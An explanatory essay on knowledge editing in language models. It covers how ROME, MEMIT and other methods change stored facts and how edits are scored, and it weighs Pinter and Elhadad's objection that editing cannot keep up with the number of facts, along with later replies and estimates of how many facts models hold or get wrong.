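# The "emptying the ocean with a spoon" objection to model editing

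## What model editing is and how a fact is changed

Model editing, which many papers call knowledge editing, means changing a trained language model's answers about chosen facts without retraining it. An editing method either alters some of the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or attaches a small addition to the model. The edit should change the answers to questions about the chosen fact and leave all other answers as they were. In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) doubted that model editing could ever keep a model correct. Whether they are right depends largely on how an edit works and what its drawbacks are.

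People want to edit models because a model's knowledge stops at a certain date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical model trained in 2019 that still rates Theresa May as more likely than Boris Johnson to be prime minister of the United Kingdom. Models also have errors from the start, because training them to continue text plausibly leads them to repeat common falsehoods. Retraining on corrected text would fix many of these errors, but it is expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of Meta's LLaMA model at 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and more than $2.4 million. A table of corrected answers that overrides the model costs almost nothing, but *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) notes that it fails when someone words the question differently.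 Editing aims to make corrections that hold when a question is reworded, without the expense of retraining.

In their short history of the field, Pinter and Elhadad list purposes for model editing besides correcting facts, including protecting privacy, removing bias and finding out how models work inside. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built ROME, the method that started the locate-then-edit family, to study how a model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they wrote that they did not intend it as a practical method for large-scale training.

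### Where a fact sits

Papers on model editing write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Norway, capital, Oslo). An edit changes only the object. The example used here is an edit from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which changes the sport in (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball) to baseball. Triples have a direction, so "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "the CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" take two separate edits.

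Nearly all the models in question are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. The feed-forward parts hold about two-thirds of the weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that these parts act as a memory, with keys in the first of their two weight matrices and values in the second. The layer compares the incoming vector with every key and outputs the sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matched.

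To test the idea, the researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students read the 25 pieces of text that triggered each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognizable pattern for every key, such as television shows or phrases ending in a time range. But the memory does not hold one fact per key. A typical input triggered hundreds of keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was one that no single value would have made.

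ROME therefore treats the second matrix, W, as a whole. Multiplying W by a key vector k gives a value vector Wk. The key represents the subject (Michael Jordan), and the value represents the information the model retrieves about him. To change a fact, ROME changes W so that this one key gives a different value.

### One edit, step by step

The "locate" step picks the layer. ROME does this with causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same sentence. The first run is normal, and the second adds noise to the subject's vectors, which lowers the probability of the right answer. The third keeps the noise but restores the clean vector at one token in one layer, and the experimenters measure how much of the lost probability returns. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points.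 Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward parts accounted for far more of the effect there than attention did.

ROME edits one preset layer rather than repeating this search for every fact. In the six-billion-weight model GPT-J, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes, that is layer 6. The paper's subtitle refers to "surprising differences" between where causal methods localize a fact and how editing behaves. The word "locate" therefore overstates what the method does, since it finds a layer that works for the model, not where a particular fact is stored.

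To compute the key, k, the editor next feeds the model short texts that end in "Michael Jordan", each with a different random opening. It reads the vector that enters W at the last token of the name in each text and averages these vectors.

The editor finds the wanted value v by making small, repeated adjustments to a vector until the model continues "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball" when that vector replaces the layer's output at that token. The search penalizes changes to how the model completes "Michael Jordan is a", to keep the model from describing him as something else altogether. The editor changes the model's weights only after finding v.

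At present W returns Wk, and it ought to return v. The gap is the residual, r = v − Wk. If the layer stored nothing else worth keeping, the smallest change to W that closes the gap would be

W′ = W + r kᵀ / (kᵀk)

where kᵀ is k written as a row. A toy case with two-number vectors shows what this does. Let W be the matrix that returns every vector unchanged, let k = (1, 1), and let the wanted value be (3, 1). Then r = (2, 0), and the new matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). It sends (1, 1) to (3, 1), as it should. The key (1, −1), which is at right angles to k, still comes out unchanged. The key (1, 0) does not: it used to return (1, 0) and now returns (2, 0), because it partly points the same way as k and so picks up half of the residual. Every edit made in this way spills onto other facts in proportion to the overlap of their keys with the edited one.

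Keys in a real model do overlap, and ROME's actual formula takes account of that:

W′ = W + r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C is a table of how the keys vary together, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. Dividing by it shifts the change away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily. W′k still equals v, and the total squared change in the outputs for the sampled keys is as small as that condition allows. If C is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the simpler one above.

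MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends this to many facts at once. It collects the keys and residuals of all the edits and solves for a single change to the matrix that minimizes the combined error on the new facts and the old keys. Each new fact no longer has to be fitted exactly, and one setting controls how much weight the old keys get. MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It starts at the lowest and gives each layer a share of the remaining gap, recomputing the keys before moving up because a change in one layer alters the input to the next. Four years later, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT to represent this family of methods. AlphaEdit, a later member of the family, allows only changes that leave the outputs for the old keys unchanged.

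### Scoring an edit

After the edit, someone has to check it, and the literature has settled on three measures.

Efficacy, which some papers call reliability, is the share of edited questions that the model answers as intended. For example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" should now lead to "baseball". Generalization is the same share for reworded versions, such as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" A model that has only memorized one string of words fails this test. Specificity, or locality, is the share of questions about other people that the model still answers as it did before the edit. Asked "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?", it should still answer "basketball". Meng and colleagues also check fluency, since a model can pass all three tests and yet produce "baseball baseball baseball" when asked for a paragraph.

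Two test sets supply most of the questions. ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is a question-answering set of real facts. In the version that Meng and colleagues used for ROME, each of the 10,000 records has a statement, a rewording and one unrelated fact, and an answer counts only if it is the model's top choice. They acknowledge that ZsRE is a weak test of specificity. The unrelated fact is chosen at random from a huge range of possible facts, while damage tends to affect facts closely related to the edited one.

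CounterFact was designed to be harder. In each of its 21,919 records, the editor must insert a false fact, so that the model cannot already have learned it. Each record also includes two rewordings and ten questions about neighbouring subjects for which the original object is correct, as basketball is for Bryant. The scoring is more lenient, though, because an edit passes if the new object becomes more probable than the true one, even if the model would not write it. Under this rule, single ROME edits to GPT-J scored 99.9% for efficacy and 99.1% for generalization. Specificity was 78.9%, against 83.0% for the unedited model. A figure of 99% in this literature may come from either this rule or the stricter one, and the two are not directly comparable.

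### Editors that work differently

Some methods skip the search for a layer and train small networks to predict the weight change. MEND, from Mitchell and colleagues, starts with the gradient, the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning on the one corrected example would push the weights. Applied directly, the gradient tends to overfit, so the model learns the one sentence and little else. MEND's networks learn to turn it into a better-aimed change by training on practice edits, which are tested with rewordings and unrelated questions. A matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries, too many for a small network to handle, but the gradient for one example is the product of two vectors, and MEND transforms those instead. The networks are trained on one fixed model, however, and each edit changes that model. In *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, Li, Jiang and colleagues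 (2025) found that such editors tend to fail after about 100 edits. They train their own version, RLEdit, on whole sequences of edits by reinforcement learning (training by reward). The reward falls when the current edit fails, recent edits fade, unrelated answers change, or the change to the weights is large. They report satisfactory performance after more than 20,000 edits, at 0.17 seconds each.

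Other methods leave the original weights alone. GRACE, from Hartvigsen and colleagues, adds a codebook to one layer. Each entry has a key (the vector that the mistaken input produced), a trained value and a radius. If a new input's vector falls within the radius of the nearest key, the stored value replaces the layer's output; otherwise the model runs as before. Neighbouring entries with the same answer can share a key, and in one test 1,000 ZsRE edits needed only 137 keys. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies one feed-forward matrix and trains the edits into the copy. A router then measures how differently the copy and the original would respond to an input, and uses the copy if the difference is large. In the WISE paper's comparison on a seven-billion-weight LLaMA model, GRACE kept 93% efficacy and full specificity after 1,000 edits but only 8% generalization, which makes it close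 to the lookup table that editing was supposed to improve on. WISE scored 77% for efficacy, 72% for generalization and 100% for specificity.

### From one edit to ten thousand

Batch editing computes a single change that makes many edits together, so they must all be available at the start. Sequential editing makes them one after another, each starting from the weights left by the previous one. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that real-world knowledge changes continuously, so sequential editing matters more for keeping a model current. It is also much harder, because long runs of edits can ruin a model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, MEMIT reached 69% efficacy with 1,000 ZsRE edits made in a batch, and 4% with the same number made one at a time. *UltraEdit* (2025), which presents a method for long runs, tests all the edited facts after the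 last edit, because testing each fact right after its own edit would miss whatever later edits had undone.

Sinitsin and colleagues stated the problem in 2020 for image classifiers and machine translation. They trained models from the outset so that later corrections would do little harm, which requires planning for edits before training. On a small image dataset, this cut the average shift in error rate after one edit from 1.77 to 0.86 percentage points. Networks that predict weight changes for language models followed in 2021. According to the MEMIT paper by Meng and colleagues, earlier work was typically limited to a few dozen facts at most, though one study had reached 75.

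MEMIT then made 10,000 edits to GPT-J in October 2022. The table gives efficacy, generalization and specificity as percentages, in that order, with the unedited model for comparison.

| Method, after 10,000 edits | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 26.4 / 25.8 / 27.0 | 15.2 / 17.7 / 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 / 64.8 / 24.1 | 99.4 / 77.0 / 46.9 |
| MEND | 19.4 / 18.6 / 22.4 | 15.7 / 18.5 / 83.0 |
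| ROME, one edit at a time | 21.0 / 19.6 / 0.9 | 50.2 / 50.4 / 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 / 89.7 / 26.6 | 98.9 / 88.6 / 73.7 |

MEND has high specificity on CounterFact because it left the model almost unchanged. Fine-tuning had high efficacy there, but the fine-tuned model could no longer write usable text. MEMIT's 26.6% on ZsRE is practically the unedited score, since GPT-J got only about a quarter of the unrelated facts right before editing. On CounterFact, where the neighbouring questions are a stricter test, MEMIT lost about ten points of specificity. The 10,000 edits took 7.44 hours, or about 2.7 seconds per fact. That number of edits is no longer the record, since RLEdit had doubled it by early 2025.

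## The objection as Pinter and Elhadad put it

Pinter and Elhadad, two computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, published their paper in December 2023 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. They object to model editing as a practice, whatever scores any single method reaches. The argument behind the title takes up about a page. They do not number its steps, but it has five premises:

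1. The world contains over 100 million notable facts. (The figure is a count of entries in Wikidata, a public database.) Even the boundary of what counts as a fact is unclear. It might or might not take in a 0.3% change in a population statistic, a new record in an obscure sport, or the whereabouts of a head of state today.
2. Facts appear and change faster than surgical edits can follow. Trying to catch up is "akin to emptying the ocean with a spoon".
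3. Editors could limit themselves to the important facts, but choosing those facts brings bias into the model, even if nobody chooses deliberately.
4. An edit should leave all other facts alone, and there are too many of them to check. Any test omits most of them, and some of those may turn out to matter.
5. Changing one fact means that others must change too, and finding a consistent set of changes is computationally hard. An editor will manage it only roughly and will probably miss facts that people rarely mention.

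Pinter and Elhadad conclude that nobody should trust editing to fix a model's errors systematically, or use a language model for a job that depends critically on editing.

Only part of this argument is about quantity. The worries about unchecked side effects and consistency apply to a single edit as much as to a million. The part about quantity is also less developed than the title suggests. Pinter and Elhadad say that facts change faster than models can be edited, but they don't estimate how many facts change in a day or how many edits an editor could make in that time. They mention batch editing as a research problem but do not cite MEMIT, which had made 10,000 edits to one model a year earlier.

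### Complaints that do not depend on scale

Much of the paper's argument would stand even if editing took no time or resources, because Pinter and Elhadad think that a language model is a poor place to keep facts. They cite LAMA, a 2019 benchmark that turned 51,000 triples into fill-in-the-blank sentences. A model of that year got about 26.5% of them right, and later studies found that even this result did not hold up when the wording varied or the answer ran to several tokens. Larger models recall more facts, but in 2023 they still did poorly on those that seldom appear in training text. A proper store of facts should also be easy to edit, give consistent answers, draw inferences and justify what it returns. Pinter and Elhadad judged that the models of the time met none of these requirements.

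Pinter and Elhadad also object that a language model draws its answer from a probability distribution, so the same question can get contradictory answers on two occasions. That variation is welcome in creative writing but is a fault in a reference work. Because training rewards plausible text, a model ought to write that Los Angeles is the capital of California if most people do. An edit can change the probability of one answer, but the model still works the same way.

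Some questions also can't be answered well with any fact. Editing a triple replaces one object with another, but no replacement would be a good answer to "Which government agency faked the moon landing?" The model should challenge the question or decline to answer it.

Finally, Pinter and Elhadad fear that editing encourages users to trust language models for facts, and to expect that editing will stop made-up answers when it cannot. Better editing might even make this worse, since people rely more on a model when they see fewer mistakes.

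Later authors have paid more attention to these complaints than to the scale of the task. The summary of the paper in *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) mentions the mismatch with the training objective and the misplaced trust, but not the number of facts. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) adds another objection unrelated to scale, that edits may work through shortcuts rather than meaning. In its tests, editing a model with a sentence of the form "X is not Y" tended to make the model answer "Y" anyway.

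### What the authors concede

Pinter and Elhadad accept that editing is useful for studying how models work, which was ROME's original purpose, and for checking how robust models are. They also admit that the alternatives to editing have faults. They prefer retrieval, which keeps facts in an outside store and lets the model cite its source. But a model with retrieval still has its old knowledge in its weights, and it can be hard to tell whether a given sentence came from the store or the weights. In one benchmark of questions about current events, GPT-3 often repeated outdated information even with newer text in its prompt. They add that continual training seems to have many of the same evaluation problems as editing.

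Pinter and Elhadad call their work an opinion paper and say they left out experiments on purpose, because data can be contested and varies with how people collect it. They ask readers to look for evidence that would support or disprove their claims.

### Does every fact need an edit?

Training already puts many of the 100 million facts into a model, so nobody has to write them all in one by one. An edit is needed only for facts that the model gets wrong, that somebody will ask about, and that no other part of the system supplies. Developers also replace their models from time to time, and a new model learns from newer text, so edits have to cover the changes since the last training run and any old errors that survived it. If that is the job, the rate at which relevant facts change is a better measure of its size than the total number of facts.

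He and colleagues also oppose editing, but they start from nearly the opposite premise. Pinter and Elhadad argue that there is too much to edit, whereas He and colleagues point out that new knowledge is small compared with the text a model learned from, and argue that changing the weights for so little can do more harm than good. Both premises could be true, since a million changed facts would be few compared with a training set but many for an editor to handle.

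Pinter and Elhadad anticipated the reply that editors need only fix what matters, and they answered it with the bias argument. Somebody has to decide what matters, and an editing team might keep up with elections in large countries and never touch those in small ones, without anyone having planned it. This is a fair warning, but it applies to every source of facts, so the need to select is not an objection to editing in particular. The people who write an encyclopedia or fill a retrieval store also choose what goes in, and an unedited model has the biases of its training text.

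A narrower version of the argument concerns accidental changes to obscure facts. Pinter and Elhadad cite evidence that facts about popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, are harder to edit out of a model than facts about obscure ones. Obscure facts may therefore be more likely to change by accident when someone edits something else, and tests for accidental changes are less likely to include them. In time the model could become dependable on a few popular subjects and useless on the rest. Retrieval does not have this problem in the same form, because adding a document to a store leaves the other documents unchanged. How serious the problem is for editing depends on how much accidental change edits cause, which experiments can measure.

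The critics could also say that a partly corrected model is hard to rely on. Someone who asks about an obscure sports record gets an equally confident answer whether or not an editor has checked that fact. Editing could therefore lower a model's error rate and still fail as a systematic remedy, because users would not know where the remaining errors are. This seems to be the best defence of the paper's conclusion, but it makes editing futile only if a model has to be right about everything, which no reference work is.

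### Can anyone check what should not change?

The claim that there are too many unchanged facts to check is partly right, since nobody can ask a model 100 million questions after each edit. But a random sample of 10,000 facts is usually enough to estimate the share of altered answers to within one percentage point, however many facts there are in total.

Testing a sample of facts can miss rare damage. Suppose an edit spoils 1,000 facts out of 100 million. A random sample of 10,000 would miss all of the spoiled facts about nine times out of ten. If one of them is the safe dose of a drug, a good average score does not make the model safe, and this is the safety problem that Pinter and Elhadad have in mind. In practice, the test questions come from benchmarks, whose designers had to think of them or find them in a database, so they are not a random sample of all facts either.

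### What the hardness results establish

The premise about consistency is the only one with mathematical results behind it. In Pinter and Elhadad's example, an edit adding the fact that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp should also make the model output that Jack is the sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects, and *One Mask to Rule Them All* still lists the failure to carry edits over to related facts among the field's problems in 2026. Pinter and Elhadad argue that this failure has a theoretical basis, since updating of this kind can be NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for all its cases would also solve many other problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve.

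They take this from work on truth maintenance systems, which date from a 1978 master's thesis by Jon Doyle at MIT. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, describes them as modules that keep track of beliefs for a larger program. The module stores rules, such as "if the spark plug is sparking, then the rotor is turning", and takes in observations about a particular car. The program can then query whether a statement follows from the rules and observations. McAllester writes that no efficient algorithm can be expected to answer every such query correctly.

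The builders of these systems avoided the difficulty by accepting that the system would miss some conclusions. The standard shortcut marks each statement as true, false or unknown and applies one rule at a time. Whenever a single rule and the existing marks force a new mark, the system adds it. For rules in a suitable form, the time this takes grows only in proportion to their total size. An example of a missed conclusion is Q, given the rules "if P then Q" and "if not P then Q". Together the rules imply Q, but when P is unknown, neither yields Q on its own, so the system leaves Q unknown.

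The Depp example is an easy case. The rule would be that if Jack is Johnny's son and Lily-Rose is Johnny's daughter, then Jack is her sibling. McAllester notes that the shortcut finds every positive conclusion for plain if-then rules like this one, so worst-case hardness does not explain why an edited model fails on a question about siblings. A likelier reason is that a language model has no explicit list of rules to apply. A separate program could work out the consequences from a database and submit them as further edits, but that would multiply the number of edits and bring back the problem of quantity.

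Some of the hardness results apply to typical cases as well as rare ones. Some truth maintenance systems record, for each statement, all the minimal sets of assumptions that would support it. Provan (1988), in *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems*, showed that for almost all logical expressions, the computation needed to find these sets grows exponentially with the number of assumptions. Furuya and Miyano (1992), in *NP-Complete Problems on Label Updating Calculation in ATMS*, showed that when a single new justification arrives, even deciding whether it yields any consistent set of assumptions is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. But a system that records every possible support does far more than an editor needs to do, since an editor only has to get the current answers right. Engineers still used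 such systems because they worked well in applications where the records stayed small.

Pinter and Elhadad apply the point to machine learning by citing Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*. That paper deals with a model that learns a series of tasks. Each task has a set of weight settings that perform well enough on it. An optimal learner must always choose weights in the overlap of all the sets so far, whatever tasks come next. To do this, it must at least be able to tell whether the sets overlap, a problem that Knoblauch and colleagues argue is NP-hard when the sets can be any polytopes (solids with flat faces).

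Their simplest example of hardness, a linear model that must keep its prediction errors below a limit, is doubtful. Linear inequalities define each set of good weights, so finding weights that belong to many such sets at once is a linear programming problem, which fast methods can solve. Hardness is more plausible for neural networks, where the sets are much more irregular.

Even taken at face value, the result concerns a learner that never fails on any earlier task in any possible sequence. An editor that kept 97% of its edits would not be optimal in this sense, though it might be very useful. Knoblauch and colleagues describe existing methods as heuristics for a hard problem. They add that many NP-hard problems have fast approximate solutions with guaranteed quality, and that nobody had yet tried to derive any for continual learning. Their other main result, that an optimal learner needs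 a perfect memory of what earlier tasks require, may matter more for editing. That need for memory helps explain why methods that store or replay old examples tend to beat methods that only restrain changes to the weights. An editor that keeps a list of its past edits and can refit them all together probably has a better chance of preserving them than one that has only the current weights.

The difficulty of keeping knowledge consistent also favours retrieval less clearly than Pinter and Elhadad suggest. They say that retrieval avoids the problem because it does not try to update the model's knowledge in a logically consistent way, but documents in a store can contradict one another too. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (2024) presents a system that rewrites stored facts when a new document arrives but still does poorly when an update has to propagate through several facts.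 Consistent answers require this work under either method, and a critic who accepts less than full consistency from retrieval can hardly demand it of editing.

### The reply from people who also find fault with editing

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, accept much of the criticism but draw a different conclusion. They treat editing as belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. They list 12 open problems, several of which are more fundamental than the amount of computation required. For example, an editor might add to a model the claim that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and no accepted theory determines which of these the model should now believe. In such a case, the consistent update that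 Pinter and Elhadad call hard to compute may not have a single right answer.

Hase and colleagues also question whether perfect consistency is worth pursuing. A person who observes something puzzling thinks about it for a while and then moves on without working out all its consequences, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. A language model that acts in the world would have to limit its reasoning in the same way. This weakens the argument from NP-hardness, since a sensible agent would not try to solve the hard problem in full. Hase and colleagues do warn that the computation could become a burden when a model needs very many edits.

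Yet they describe editing as "a necessary and important research direction", in explicit contrast to Pinter and Elhadad. They think models in use should be able to learn new facts over time, and that people should be able to control individual beliefs in them. Changes to the original training or fine-tuning do not seem to achieve this efficiently. They also cite safety uses, including removing sensitive information and, in future, adjusting beliefs that guide how a model behaves.

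This does not fully answer the objection. People may need something they cannot have, and Hase and colleagues do not dispute how many facts there are or how fast they change. But the task they describe is often smaller than the one Pinter and Elhadad criticize. A developer who wants to remove certain dangerous information from a model has a limited list to work through and does not need to keep up with every change in the world. Retrieval cannot replace editing in that case, because adding text to the prompt does not remove anything from the weights. The two papers disagree most directly about models in everyday use, where Hase and colleagues want editing to work, while Pinter and Elhadad want nobody to depend on it.

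### Four questions inside "can it scale?"

People who argue about whether editing can scale may mean speed, retention, damage or coverage, and answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Part of the objection is about whether anyone can make edits fast enough. At MEMIT's rate of about 2.7 seconds per fact, 100 million edits would take roughly eight and a half years, running continuously. At the 0.17 seconds that Li and colleagues report for RLEdit, they would take about 200 days. Both estimates assume that the rate would hold for far more edits than either group tried. Even so, an argument based on speed alone can quickly become outdated as editing methods improve.

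Retention is whether earlier edits survive later ones. A fast method is no help if the thousandth edit wipes out the first. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports that locate-then-edit methods gradually get worse as the number of edited facts grows, and attributes this to small errors building up. The paper promotes a rival method, which is a reason to treat its comparison with caution.

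Damage is any change beyond the intended edit, from altered neighbouring facts to a lost ability to write a sentence. It can occur even if every edit lasts. In the same experiments, AlphaEdit's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell as edits accumulated, although the method is designed to protect existing knowledge. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025), however, reports 10,000 sequential edits to an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model with no noticeable loss on other tasks, in about 40% of the time that other methods took. It concludes that editing methods "can indeed be scaled".

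Coverage, which includes the bias problem, is whether anyone can find the right facts to edit and choose well among them. Faster or gentler editing doesn't improve it. As He and colleagues point out, someone has to keep identifying new facts as the world changes, and the related facts are hard to collect. If the United States has a new president, many details about his family may become relevant too, down to the school a grandchild attends. Old errors are no easier to find. Hase and colleagues note that as models learn more, their remaining mistakes are on harder questions, for which reliable answers are also harder to get. Nearly all tests of editing turn true answers into false ones, so the experimenters don't have to find the model's errors. The benchmark supplies the list of edits, which a developer with a real model would have to compile.

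## How many facts there are, how many are wrong and how fast they change

The objection's best-known number comes from Wikidata, which volunteers and automated programs maintain. Pinter and Elhadad cite its count of items, which was 107,323,022 on 17 October 2023. An item is anything one can make statements about, such as Johnny Cash, gorillas or the 1988 Summer Olympics. The facts are the statements. Cash, for example, is one item, and his date of birth and his occupation are two statements attached to it. The number of facts is much larger than the number of items.

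*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Wikidata has 113 million entities and 1.62 billion statements, or about 14 statements per entity. A count from early 2025 put the statements at 1.65 billion, and by 2026 Wikidata had about 122 million items. Counting each statement as a fact, there are some 15 times as many facts as Pinter and Elhadad said. Commercial databases are larger still. Google said in May 2020 that its Knowledge Graph, which supplies the fact boxes in its search results, held 500 billion facts about five billion entities.

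Much of Wikidata is material that hardly anyone would ask a language model about. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, reports that records of scholarly articles have always made up about a third of Wikidata's items. The most used relation, "cites work", links a publication to another in its reference list. It had over 313 million uses by October 2026, which is nearly a fifth of all statements if the total has stayed near 1.65 billion.

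For *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) wanted only the part of Wikidata that people might ask questions about. They took a cleaned copy from January 2022 and left out web addresses, images, coordinates and every subject without a Wikipedia page. Where a subject and relation had several objects, they kept one at random. That left 46 million triples about 10.5 million entities. The same database can yield 46 million facts or 1.65 billion, depending on what counts as a fact. Pinter and Elhadad's figure of 100 million falls within that range, but only by luck. Their remark that the boundary of a fact is unclear is better supported than their figure.

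### Asking a model for everything it knows

Only a model's errors need edits, so the model's contents matter more than the full set of facts in the world. Most tests of a model's knowledge use questions written in advance, so they miss whatever the writers did not think to ask. GPTKB, a database extracted from a language model, avoids this problem by using each answer to generate the next questions.

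*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 version, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers began with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and prompted the model to generate triples about him. The model then picked out the named things among the objects of those triples, such as a university or a town. Each of these became a new subject, and the researchers repeated the process until they were ten steps away from Bush. Afterwards, a program merged relations that had nearly the same name. The run took 18 days, cost $14,136 in OpenAI fees, and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities.

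The team drew 1,000 triples at random and had an automated system check them against web search results. It judged 75.5% true, 5% plausible and 19.5% false. People also checked 100 triples by hand. They found 75% correct and 14% false, and could not judge the other 11%, mostly because the triples made no sense. If these shares hold for the whole collection, it contains between 14 million and 19.5 million false statements. The lower figure is less certain because a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

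These numbers are only a lower bound on what GPT-4.1 knows. The search could reach only subjects within ten links of Bush. The results also depended on the prompt, which suggested 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for obscure ones. In the first GPTKB, which Hu and colleagues built from the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the model returned ten triples for 860,000 subjects, 50 for another 66,000, and close to one of those numbers for most of the others. The model seems to have stopped where the prompt suggested, whether or not it could have produced more facts.

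Repeating a question also brings out more facts. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Bush 100 times. In 52 of the runs it gave about 21 triples each, and together those runs contained 79 different triples. Some of the 79 were rewordings of each other, so there are fewer than 79 facts, but a single run still misses a good part of them. Rewording also inflates the size of the whole database, because one fact can enter it several times. The first GPTKB has separate entries for "Elbe River", "River Elbe", "The Elbe River" and "Elbe".

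### A false answer may be a guess

Some false answers are errors the model learned, such as a wrong birth date that many websites repeat. Others are guesses the model makes when asked, without having stored any particular answer. GPTKB's 14 to 19.5 million false triples include both kinds, so the figure overstates the number of stored errors among the extracted facts.

Language models are easily prompted to guess. The GPTKB prompt included an instruction to return an empty list for unknown subjects, yet GPT-4o-mini still generated new characters by counting upwards, from "Agent 71" to "Agent 72" and from "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" to "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) tested for such guessing with 100 subjects that do not exist, among them a "Valdora Strait" and a "Gulf of Varennes". GPT-5.4 generated 213 claims about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 generated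 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout generated 617 about 91.

An edit can replace a wrong birth date that a model has learned. But if the model was guessing, the edit supplies only that one missing fact, and the model will still invent a birth date for the next obscure person. Teaching a model to admit ignorance could remove many guesses at once. Asking the same question several times would help to separate learned errors from guesses, since a learned error should recur while a guess should vary, but the GPTKB checks judged each triple only once.

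### What newer models state

Giordano and Razniewski put the same kind of open request to 20 models in September and October 2026. They drew 500 subjects at random from Wikipedia, leaving out very short articles, and collected the article and up to 20 web documents for each subject. A separate language model then judged how many of the tested model's statements these texts supported, how many they contradicted, and how many of the texts' facts the tested model had mentioned. The table gives percentages for six of the models.

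| Model | Statements supported | Statements contradicted | Reference facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1 | 4.7 | 26.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 2.8 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3 | 4.1 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 5.8 | 24.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.5 | 18.2 | 6.7 |

No model mentioned more than 35% of the reference facts. Across all 20 models, the texts contradicted 7% of the models' statements and left 44% undecided. An undecided statement may well be true, because the judge saw only the ten most relevant passages for each one. For example, one model placed a college in Rajarhat, but the passages mentioned only Kolkata, the city that includes Rajarhat.

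The 7% contradiction rate in the 2026 test is well below the 14 to 19.5% of statements that are false in GPTKB, but the samples differ. Every subject in the 2026 test has a Wikipedia article of reasonable length, whereas more than half of the subjects in GPTKB v1.5 have no Wikidata entry. The 7% also excludes undecided statements, some of which must be wrong.

Models leave out facts they know, so the low share of facts they mentioned understates their knowledge. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people in one part of the study, which Giordano and Razniewski interpret as deliberate restraint, perhaps from safety training. When they raised Claude Opus 4.6 from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest, the share of reference facts it mentioned rose from 17% to 31%, while the share of its statements that the texts supported fell from 71% to 54%. The model already held the extra facts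 at the lowest setting, so an editor can't get a complete list of a model's errors just by asking it what it knows.

### How much a model can hold

If models were already full, each new fact would have to displace an old one. Hu and colleagues roughly estimated how much space a fact takes up. They extracted 101 million triples from GPT-4o-mini, which has about eight billion weights according to press reports, and this works out at 79 weights per triple. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so any error in the reported figure would change the estimate proportionally. The count of triples is also uncertain, because web searches confirmed only 31% of them and another 61% were merely plausible. Hu and colleagues also derive a much lower figure, about four weights per triple, from work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li on artificial data, but doubt that it applies to real facts.

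Even at the higher figure of 79 weights per statement, all 1.65 billion Wikidata statements would fit into about 130 billion weights. At four per statement, they would need fewer than seven billion. A large model, at least, is therefore unlikely to run out of space for edits. Adding the facts cleanly is harder, and the experiment by He, Wang and Wang gives an idea of how much harder.

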